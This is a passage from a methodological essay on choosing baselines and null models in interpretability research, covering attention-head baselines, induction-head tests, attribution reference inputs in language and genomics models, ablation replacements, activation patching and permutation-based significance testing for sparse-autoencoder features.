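Htut and colleagues also tested a BERT with random weights. Its best head found adjectives with an accuracy of 11.1%. The trained model's 84.0% is more than seven times this baseline, but only 1.07 times the accuracy of the fixed offset. Random networks were a strong baseline for SAE features because they preserve the identity of words, but they are a weak one for heads, probably because random weights give a head no preference for neighbouring words.

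No single head tracked grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues' best head was 34.5% accurate across all relations, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the word to the right. Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from each head's attention and compared them with a trivial tree that branches to the right at every word. The trained models usually did better, but not by much, even though their trees started from the correct root and the trivial tree did not.

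A head that beats the best offset may still do no better than another simple rule. Clark and colleagues tested whether heads link a mention of something, such as "she", to an earlier mention of the same thing. The best head was right 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A short list of rules, which also checked number, gender and person, reached 69%. Such rules are therefore enough to explain the head's accuracy, though this doesn't show that the head follows them.

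### Why induction heads are tested on random tokens

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a passage contains "Dr Okafor" and later repeats "Dr", the head attends to "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next word. In ordinary text, this behavior is hard to distinguish from knowledge of common word pairs. A head that attends from "New" to an earlier "York" could be responding to the repetition or to the usual association between the words.

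Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. They draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

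Random tokens remove grammar, topic and ordinary word associations, so only the repetition predicts what comes next. The test is still standard. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) repeats sequences of 128 random tokens once and counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.005, so 0.3 is far above chance. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3 on a similar test, and some scored as high as 0.98.

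The test does not control for distance, however. When a sequence of 128 tokens repeats, the correct target is always 127 tokens back, so a head that always looked that far back would get a perfect score. Such heads may not exist, but varying the length of the sequence would rule them out. Sinks can also affect the scores. Olsson and colleagues note that some heads that matched prefixes in real text had anomalously low scores without a start token.

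A high score shows that a head can perform induction, but not how much it does so on natural text. Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model processed four novels. On average, only 1.7% of the attention outside sinks went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads differed widely, and one in layer 18 put about half of its attention on tokens that followed an earlier match.

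Natural text also requires a head to choose between possible successors, which the test rarely does. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that words such as "the" and "New" can have many successors within a single text, whereas a random token in the test nearly always has only one. In the novels Oskin used, some heads chose among earlier occurrences of a word based on more than the words just before it. For example, they continued "said the" with "sergeant" from a passage hundreds of tokens earlier that read "said my convict to the sergeant".

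A low score on the random-token test is also hard to interpret. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. Random tokens have no meaning to copy, so a head that copies concepts could score low. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used the test to argue that its "opinion heads" are not induction heads. Their low scores are good evidence that these heads don't simply continue literal repetitions, but the heads could still match opinions by meaning.

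### What recent studies compare heads with

Most of the recent studies that assign functions to attention heads compare those heads with random ones. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) assigned eight functions, including knowledge recall and logical reasoning, to heads in Llama-3.1-8B. It then compared switching off the top heads for a function with switching off the same number of random heads. *HeadMem* (2026) studied heads that retrieve information relevant to a question, and compared a set of 64 with ten random sets of the same size.

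*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also compared retrieval heads with random heads. Switching off the retrieval heads ruined the model's recall, while switching off random heads did not. But when the paper identified retrieval heads using a second method, the two sets overlapped by only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. A comparison with random heads is therefore not enough to establish which heads are retrieval heads.

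Random heads may also lie in different layers from the selected ones, or attend to different parts of the input. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) controlled for this in a model that processes images and text, using random sets matched to the selected heads by layer and others matched by both layer and how much attention they gave the image. Seven of the eight selected sets had a larger effect than all 20 random sets of each kind, so layer and attention to the image don't explain the importance of those seven. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tried to match random heads by layer and by how much removing them damaged the model's performance, but the damage match was imperfect.

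*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) looked for heads that produce country names. For a more informative comparison, it also selected heads whose outputs, converted directly into word predictions, favoured words related to countries. Switching these off damaged answers about countries and other answers equally, so they were important for answering questions but not specific to countries.

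*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested whether the head is the right unit to label by dividing the dimensions of a vision model into random groups the size of heads. The real heads were only slightly more specialised than these random groups.

Comparing selected heads with random ones tests whether they matter more than others, but not whether they respond to a relation rather than to distance. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took four subject heads in GPT-2 that had already passed Voita and colleagues' positional baseline and compared them with 500 random sets of four other heads. The subject heads had a significantly larger influence on the model's predictions by one measure but not by another.

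A researcher can also keep the head and compare its activations from different prompts. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) copied a head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying in an activation from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore probably carrying more general information about the prompt, rather than the instruction to add.

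Two studies use a head's own usual attention as the baseline, which is better suited to supporting a claim about a relation. Oskin divided the attention on each token by the head's average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, tokens after a one-word match received 1.71 times that average, and tokens after a two-word match received 3.80 times. This baseline controls for distance but not for the kind of token.

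In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) preserve the tokens instead. For each pair of words, they average a head's attention from one to the other over a corpus, then use these averages to predict its attention in a new passage, ignoring word order. Induction heads differed markedly from these predictions, but so did heads that respond to position, which made up five of the 20 GPT-2 heads that differed most.

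### A null model that preserves distance and frequency

A stricter null model would preserve both distance and token frequency, much as the dinucleotide shuffle preserves the counts of adjacent bases. It can do this by shuffling which pairs of tokens count as related:

1. Choose a direction, such as from nouns to determiners. List every pair that consists of a source token and another token it can attend to in the same sentence, and mark the related pairs.
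2. Remove pairs whose target is a likely sink, such as the start token or the first word. Leave the other weights unscaled, and record how much attention was removed.
3. Group the pairs so that each group has the same distance and direction, the same part of speech for the source, and similar target frequencies.
4. Compute the attention share or top-link accuracy over the related pairs.
5. Shuffle the "related" labels within each group and compute the score again.
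6. Repeat the shuffle at least 1,000 times and compute the p-value.

The labels never leave their group, so every shuffle keeps the same number of related pairs at each distance and frequency. For the effect size, the researcher can compare related and unrelated pairs directly:

T = Σ n_g a_g / N

T₀ = Σ n_g b_g / N

Here n_g is the number of related pairs in group g, N is the total number of related pairs across all groups, and a_g and b_g are the average scores of the group's related and unrelated pairs. T / T₀ measures the enrichment with distance and frequency held fixed.

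Consider an invented corpus with 1,000 nouns that have determiners. The determiner is one word back for 520 of them ("the garden") and two words back for 480 ("the old garden"). The unrelated pairs also have very common words as targets. There are 480 at one word back, such as "of" in "of contracts", and 720 at two words back, such as "in" in "in the garden". Three heads would have these top-link accuracies:

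| What the head attends to | Related pairs (T) | Matched unrelated pairs (T₀) | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous word | 52% | 52% | 1.0 |
| The nearest very common word | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
| The noun's determiner, with some errors | 94% | 5% | 19 |

The head that attends to the previous word gets the same score in every shuffle, so its p-value is 1. The head that attends to the nearest very common word passes the test, even though it doesn't detect determiners specifically. It passes because a nearer common word, such as "the" in "in the garden", draws its attention away from 600 of the 720 unrelated targets at two words back, but from none of the related ones. Grouping the pairs by whether another common word lies between the two words would reduce this head's enrichment to 1. As with shuffled text, the test rules out only explanations based on properties that the shuffle preserves.

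Finer groups leave fewer pairs to shuffle. If every pair in a group is related, shuffling can't change its labels, so researchers should report how many related pairs share a group with an unrelated pair. The p-value also needs adjusting if they tried many heads or if many pairs come from the same document.

If the model processes text from left to right, the researcher should leave out pairs that can be told apart only by later words. In "the court ruled", "the" belongs to "court", but in "the court records" it belongs to "records". The model's input up to "court" is the same in both phrases, so even a perfect determiner head would attend from "court" to "the" in both. Including such pairs would make the head look worse than it is.

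An objection similar to Forsdyke's is that determiners are often next to their nouns because of English grammar, so attending to the previous word may be part of how a model finds them. Voita and colleagues found that heads that attend to neighbouring words were among the most important in their translation models. A head that fails this test may therefore still help the model process determiners, but "previous word" describes its attention better than "determiner".

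## Which reference input should an attribution or ablation score use?

Attention weights measure how much a head draws from each token, but not how much each token changes the model's output. Attribution methods address this by dividing a change in output, f(x) − f(x₀), among the parts of the input. Here x is the real input and x₀ is a reference input that the researcher chooses as the background for comparison.

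Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced a method called DeepLIFT. It gives each part i of the input a contribution Cᵢ, and the contributions follow a sum rule:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = f(x) − f(x₀)

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follows the same rule. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the input and averages the output's slope along the way:

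IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα

The slope at the input alone can miss the effect of changing that input. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Integrated gradients, with x = 0 as the reference, attributes this full change to x.

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, both methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ). Any component that is the same in the input and the reference scores zero, however large its weight.

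The reference determines the total attribution but not how a method divides it among the inputs. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, and these are both 0 at the reference and 1 and 3 at the input being explained, the total is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the first input, while another method that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss assigns half to each.

### Zeros, base frequencies and shuffles

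Models of DNA usually represent each base as four numbers, with a 1 for the base present and 0s for the other three. Researchers have mainly used three kinds of reference input.

The simplest reference input is all zeros, which *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* interprets as a sequence of unknown bases. It preserves no properties of real DNA, and *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* warns that it may not be meaningful in genomics. Its effect also depends on the model. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, normalises the first layer's weights so that a zero input has the same effect on that layer as the average of the four bases.

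The second kind sets every position to the base frequencies of the background. Shrikumar and colleagues used 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T, the frequencies with which they had generated their artificial DNA. This keeps the background's average composition but loses the particular sequence's composition and any relationship between neighbouring bases.

The third kind of reference is a set of shuffled copies of the sequence that keep its dinucleotide counts, and the scores are averaged over these copies. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20 shuffles per sequence, and *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses 10.

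An invented example shows how much the choice of reference matters. A model counts how many times C is followed by G, and its input is a sequence of 200 bases with 30 CG pairs. For references with fractional values, the model multiplies the C value at each position by the G value at the next and adds up the 199 products.

| Reference | Output on the reference | Total attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 30 |
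| 0.25 for every base | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 8.0 | 22.0 |
| Dinucleotide shuffles | 30 | 0 |

The uniform reference gives a large total because the sequence has more CG pairs than random DNA with equal base frequencies. The shuffles give a total of zero because each one also has exactly 30 CG pairs. Both totals are correct, since the model responds to CG pairs but not to anything beyond the pair counts.

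Individual scores can be nonzero even when their total is zero. If the shuffles spread the CG pairs evenly, any two neighbouring positions hold a CG pair in about 15% of the shuffles. Each CG pair in the original then gets an average score of about 0.85, and every other pair of neighbours gets about −0.15. A plot of the highest scores would still highlight the CG pairs, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that their arrangement matters. Reporting the total alongside the plot would help prevent this.

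Shuffled references can also conflict with other parts of the input. *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* describes a model that receives a DNA sequence and its methylation, a chemical mark found mainly on CG pairs. Shuffling moved the CG pairs away from their methylation values, so the model received unrealistic combinations along the path from the reference to the input. The methylation scores had spikes that were probably spurious. The solution was to score the sequence with methylation held roughly constant, then score methylation with the sequence held constant.

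Real sequences avoid some of these problems. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* uses 32 sequences with no starting points for gene transcription, so that the reference output is low. Like matched natural text, these references are realistic but differ from the input in many ways at once.

*Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of methods in genetics, found no consensus on how to choose a reference. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest starting by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

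### How much of a motif would a random score recover?

Researchers often judge attribution methods by whether the highest scores fall on a known motif. This test needs a background of its own, because even random scores will sometimes overlap the motif. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, calculate how often. They take the stretch with the highest total attribution, equal in length to the motif, and measure the share s of the motif that it covers. For a motif of length L placed at random in a window of N bases, the expected share is

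π = L / (N − L + 1)

They then correct the score for chance:

adjusted score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

An adjusted score of 0 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect recovery. Han and Kim applied the formula for π to 268 transcription factors from the UniBind database, using windows of 512 bases. The motifs were 6 to 21 bases long, so the chance level ranged from 0.012 to 0.043. The same raw score can therefore be well above chance for one factor and close to chance for another.

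For five factors, they also trained classifiers to separate binding sites from other DNA with similar G and C content, and computed integrated gradients. Because the windows were centred on binding sites, they based the chance levels on where the motifs actually lay, which made those levels 1.6 to 2 times as high as under uniform placement.

| Factor | Raw recovery | Chance level | Adjusted score |
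|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

(Han and Kim present these recovery values as their own measurements, although their list of limitations describes them as read from a published plot.)

An earlier benchmark by Zhou, Huang and Li reported good recovery for CTCF and MAX, weaker recovery for GATA1, and almost none for TBP and SP1. Han and Kim argue that the correction reduces these three groups to two, because GATA1 belongs with the successes. The two groups are clear, but GATA1 ranks above MAX on raw recovery even without the correction. Its exact rank is also uncertain, because its adjusted score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 across five training runs, while the score for MAX ranged from 0.28 to 0.33 across three. The correction is more useful for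 TBP and SP1, because it shows that their small positive scores are no better than chance.

Han and Kim use the uniform null only to set the origin, the score that counts as zero. To test whether a score is significantly above chance, they recommend a null model that preserves dinucleotides, and they use shuffled controls. They justify this by citing Ferkingstad and colleagues' argument that stricter null models mainly change a statistic's variance, not its expected value. But their chance levels rose by up to a factor of two when they accounted for the motifs' positions, so the origin can depend on the null model too.

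The motif-finding program in Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues' *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) can also use shuffled sequences. A researcher can compute attribution scores on them, and the program uses those scores as the null distribution to identify stretches of sequence that score unusually high. Here the shuffled sequences show how high scores get by chance, whereas a shuffled reference is the baseline from which each score measures change.

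Shuffled controls also help explain the low scores for TBP and SP1. The classifiers gave shuffled binding sites much higher outputs than negative examples, by 0.72 for TBP and 0.64 for SP1, so they could often detect a binding site without its motif, and a faithful attribution method need not highlight a motif the classifier doesn't rely on. But the gap for MAX was 0.69, and its motif was recovered fairly well. A classifier with a high output on shuffles may therefore still use the motif when it is present.

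The same experiments show that the choice of reference can reverse the sign of a result. For TBP, the average output was 0.745 on real binding sites, 0.187 on fully masked sequences and 0.983 on random ones. By the sum rule, the total attribution would be about +0.56 relative to the masked sequences and −0.24 relative to the random ones.

Masking doesn't always represent an absence of evidence either. The CTCF classifier output 0.596 for fully masked sequences, which still counts as a prediction of binding. Masking the highest-scoring quarter of the bases raised its output from 0.676 to 0.767. Han and Kim therefore recommend reporting the output on a fully masked input before using masking to evaluate an attribution method.

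In their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing attribution scores with a random baseline and considering shuffled controls, but Han and Kim found that the benchmark's own motif-overlap scores are reported without either.

### Replacing activations inside a language model

For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference in which every token's embedding is zero. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The zero reference keeps none of the input's vocabulary, so it can't separate a feature's response to legal language from its response to a word such as "pursuant".

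Ablation makes the same kind of comparison inside the model. A researcher replaces a component's activation and measures how much the output changes, so the replacement is the reference. When the replacement comes from a run on another prompt, researchers call the method activation patching.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to the score of the correct next word on every text, and another 0.5 on legal text. Legal text makes up 3% of the corpus, as in the earlier invented example. If the head's contribution simply adds to the score, ablating it on legal text gives these results:

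| Replacement | Contribution that remains | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mean over the corpus | 2.015 | 0.485 |
| Mean over legal text | 2.5 | 0 |
| Activation from a matched non-legal prompt | 2 | 0.5 |

Only 0.5 points of the head's contribution are specific to legal text. Zero ablation gives 2.5 points, while mean ablation shows no effect if the mean is computed over legal text. A researcher who reports "mean ablation" therefore also needs to report which texts went into the mean.

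The common replacements preserve different things:

| Replacement | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing about the component's activations | It removes output that the model needs for every task |
| Mean | The average of each dimension | It hides anything constant across the texts averaged, and the average may resemble no real activation |
| Gaussian noise with matched moments | The mean and variance of each dimension | It loses the correlations between dimensions |
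| Resampled activation | The full distribution of the component's activations | It can bring in information that conflicts with the rest of the prompt |
| Activation from a counterfactual prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | It can't detect the shared part, and it depends on which words differ |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also distinguishes a head's mean output from its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The study uses zero ablation because its versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

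Zero and mean ablation give similar results when the mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with mean activations near zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero.

Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results on a specific task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on a set of school mathematics problems by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. The difference between the selected and random heads is so large that the choice of ablation method hardly matters.

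The choice of reference input matters more for weaker effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when other heads stop working. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, with resampling and Gaussian noise in between. A ranking based on removing heads together scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacements. Backup heads do little until the main heads are gone, so removing one head at a time is a poor test for them whichever replacement is used.

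Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. Researchers sometimes keep only the selected heads, ablate the rest, and check whether the model still performs the task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) points out that a good result under zero ablation may come from removing heads that interfere with the task. In its experiments on a Llama model, one set of heads did well on this test, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the heads the study had identified as important.

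Even with a suitable replacement value, researchers must still choose which components to use as controls. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and other blocks most important for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own components usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But with one selection method, removing a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing those selected for other tasks. The selected components were therefore important, but mostly not specific to one task. These experiments used zero ablation, and the conclusions held under mean ablation.

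### Noise and counterfactual prompts

Another approach is to corrupt the prompt, then restore one component's original activation and measure how far this recovers the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of important words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

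The first experiment was a search for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the early-middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from word replacement. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have had much stronger evidence that those layers store facts than one who used only word replacement.

The second task used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. On ordinary prompts they gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With noise added to the second "John", they divided their attention between "Mary" (26%) and the first "John" (21%). When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally, attending mainly to "John", now the correct answer.

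Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms as well as removing information, and they recommend word replacement where possible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes a similar recommendation and warns that results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than usual, the model can still recover the correct answer.

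Many automated methods still usually use counterfactual prompts as the reference. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of the two methods Li and Subramani used, averages the slope along the line from the corrupted input to the original. This estimates the effects of all components at once, but the estimates depend on how the researcher corrupted the prompt.

The words changed in the reference prompt determine which components the test can find. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is the answer but keeps the same two names in the prompt. Replacing both earlier names also changes which names are available to copy.

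To test whether a head carries information about legal subject matter, a researcher should therefore use near-minimal pairs of prompts, like those in the apology example.

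## How is significance computed across thousands of features and dependent tokens?

After choosing a background, a researcher must then estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. The usual method is to shuffle the concept labels many times and recompute the test statistic each time. This is valid only if the shuffled units are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of the labels would be equally likely if the feature had no association with the concept. Tokens rarely meet this condition, because words tend to repeat within a document. A court judgment that contains "plaintiff" once usually contains it many more times, so a feature that responds to "plaintiff" also fires repeatedly in that judgment.

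### Documents as the unit

Suppose legal documents make up 15% of a corpus, and a feature fires ten times in each of 20 documents. Six of the 20 are legal, so 60 of the 200 firings are in legal text, compared with an expected 30. If the firings were independent, the probability of 60 or more would be below one in ten million. But all ten firings in a document share its label, so the researcher has only 20 independent observations. The probability that at least six of 20 documents are legal is about 0.07, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

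The effective sample size is approximately

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of firings, m is the number of firings per document, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two firings in the same document. In the legal example ρ is 1, so n_eff is 200/10 = 20. A concept such as apology varies within documents, so ρ might be 0.2, and n_eff would be about 71. Shuffling the labels token by token removes this correlation and makes the null distribution too narrow by a factor of √(n / n_eff), which is about 3.2 for the legal example and 1.7 for the apology one. Placing clustered binding sites independently causes the same error.

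Linguists met this problem when comparing word counts between collections of text. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the name "Matilda" in the British National Corpus, which occurs 408 times in fiction by men and 169 times in fiction by women. Tests that treat every word as independent give a p-value below 0.0001. But the name appears in only five of the 409 texts, and all 408 uses by men are in one text.

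To check how common such errors are, they divided the texts at random into two sets of 200, repeated this 500 times, and tested 3,302 words each time. No real difference existed between the sets, so a valid test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column shows the share of words for which the p-values clearly failed to do so:

| Test | What it treats as independent | p-value for "Matilda" | Words with unreliable p-values |
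|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Words | < 0.0001 | 57.6% |
| Log-likelihood ratio | Words | < 0.0001 | 65% |
| Inter-arrival time | Gaps between uses of a word | 0.58 | 16.3% |
| Welch's t-test | Texts | 0.44 | 4.8% |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | Texts | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap | Texts | 0.78 | 3.6% |

When Lijffijt and colleagues randomly assigned single words to the two sets instead of whole texts, the chi-squared test no longer gave too many small p-values, so the grouping of words into texts had caused the errors. The inter-arrival time test resamples the gaps between occurrences, much like the distance-preserving null model for binding sites. It still failed for some common, evenly spread words, perhaps because the gaps within a text are correlated. Shuffling the gaps between a feature's firings may therefore be inadequate for text, and moving whole documents is safer.

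Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. He split 820 texts at random into two halves and computed a component of the chi-squared statistic for each word. This component should average 0.5, but it averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words. Kilgarriff argues that the null hypothesis is never true because nobody chooses words at random, so a test will reject it whenever there is enough data. Koplenig (2019) argues that linguists should abandon significance tests because text collections do not meet the sampling assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language.

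Lijffijt and colleagues reply that a bad assumption about words in one test does not rule out a test with a better assumption. I find this convincing for Kilgarriff's experiment because tests on whole texts passed almost the same check.

Koplenig's objection limits what we can conclude from a significant result. Ferkingstad and colleagues point out that a Monte Carlo test supports conclusions only about the observed data, so shuffling document labels can show that a feature and a concept are associated in this corpus, but not in English generally. Kilgarriff's point about large samples still applies to tests on whole documents.

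The right unit to shuffle is sometimes larger or smaller than a document. Fifty contracts written from one template should be shuffled as a single unit. If the concept varies within documents, a researcher can shuffle blocks of text, as long as the blocks are longer than the usual burst. A researcher can still match on words when shuffling whole documents. For the legal feature, the researcher can compute the share of each document's uses of "shall" and "pursuant" on which the feature fires, then shuffle the "legal" labels among documents.

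Some recent studies of language models choose their units this way. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) runs a model several times on each problem but reduces the runs to one number per problem before testing. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups, partly by copying activations between prompts about different groups. Each experiment used 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions per pair, and Robbani computed p-values from the 12 pairs, not the 240 items. The test randomly reverses the sign of each pair's effect, which allows only 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, so no p-value can be below about 0.0002.

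### How many permutations a search needs

If an SAE has 16,384 features and none is associated with a concept, about 819 will pass a test at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The threshold for each feature becomes 0.05 / 16,384, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Permutation p-values can only get this small with a great many permutations. Recall that if b of n permutations give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, then

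p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why a p-value from n random permutations can't be zero. Without an association, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so the probability that b or fewer of the permuted statistics reach it is (b + 1) / (n + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 / (n + 1), and a feature needs at least 327,679 permutations to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

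Using b/n instead removes this limit but makes the test invalid. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had a real difference, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero, and those genes would stay significant under any correction, since zero times any number is zero. With the same number of permutations, using b/n would produce about 16 false findings among 16,384 SAE features.

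*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the p-value formula that adds one to the numerator and denominator is exact. Most researchers allow permutations to repeat, which makes the p-value slightly too large. This matters mainly when there are few distinct arrangements.

### Testing the largest statistic

A cheaper method builds a single null distribution for the whole search:

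1. Shuffle the concept labels among the documents.
2. Compute the statistic for every feature, and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times.
4. Compare each feature's real statistic with the recorded maxima, using the same formula for p.

If no feature is associated with the concept, a false finding occurs only when the largest statistic computed with the real labels exceeds nearly all of the recorded maxima. At a threshold of 0.05, this happens at most 5% of the time, however many features there are. The model doesn't need to process the text again, because shuffling changes only the labels. The method also accounts for features that nearly duplicate one another, whereas Bonferroni counts each as a separate test.

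Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this test on Qwen3-1.7B. They compared its answers to introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", with its answers to practical ones, such as requests for recipes. For each of about 32,000 features, they computed the difference in average activation between 1,633 introspective answers with philosophical vocabulary and 1,994 practical answers. The largest difference was 31.55. When they randomly divided the answers 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

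However, they shuffled individual answers, even though the model had answered each of the 40 prompts 100 times and answers to the same prompt are likely to resemble one another. In the worst case, if all 100 answers to each prompt were identical, the null maxima would be roughly ten times as large, averaging about 14 and occasionally exceeding 31.55. Real answers vary, so the result would probably hold, but shuffling whole prompts would be the proper test.

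The choice of statistic matters too, because features with large activations can dominate the maximum and hide a strong association in a feature with smaller activations. Rescaling can help, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that dividing by the spread across all features made random labels look stronger than the real ones, because shuffling the labels had shrunk that spread. Dividing each feature's difference by that feature's own variability would avoid this.

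Robbani applied the same kind of test to Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads. Each head's score was the correlation between how differently it represents pairs of groups and how differently those groups answer surveys. When the group labels were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 that would be impressive for a head chosen in advance can therefore arise by chance when the head is picked as the best of 1,024.

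### Controlling the false discovery rate

Avoiding even one false finding is a strict aim for a researcher who expects to find hundreds of features. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / M

where M is the number of tests and q is the chosen rate. The researcher then accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. For example, suppose 200 of 16,384 features have p-values of 0.001 or less. Chance alone would produce about 16 of these, or 8% of the 200, so all 200 pass at q = 0.1.

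This procedure can also need far fewer permutations. At q = 0.1, it needs 819 if 200 features reach the smallest possible p-value, but 163,839 if only one does.

The standard procedure's guarantee holds when tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Tests on SAE features may not meet this condition, especially when only a fixed number of features can fire on each token, because one feature firing can then keep another from firing. A stricter version of the procedure allows any dependence but detects fewer real associations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the standard procedure separately within each task.

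### Knockoffs

A feature can pass all these tests merely because it tends to fire alongside another feature associated with the concept. The knockoff method tests whether a feature adds information about the concept once the other features are known. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to SAE features.

The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature without using the concept labels. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. If the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance Σ, a researcher can centre them at zero and compute

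X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + E

Here X holds the activations, X̃ holds the knockoffs, and E is random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The diagonal matrix S sets how much each knockoff differs from its original. The knockoffs then have the same covariances with one another as the originals do.

Enkhbayar trained one classifier on the features and knockoffs together, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each feature's score is

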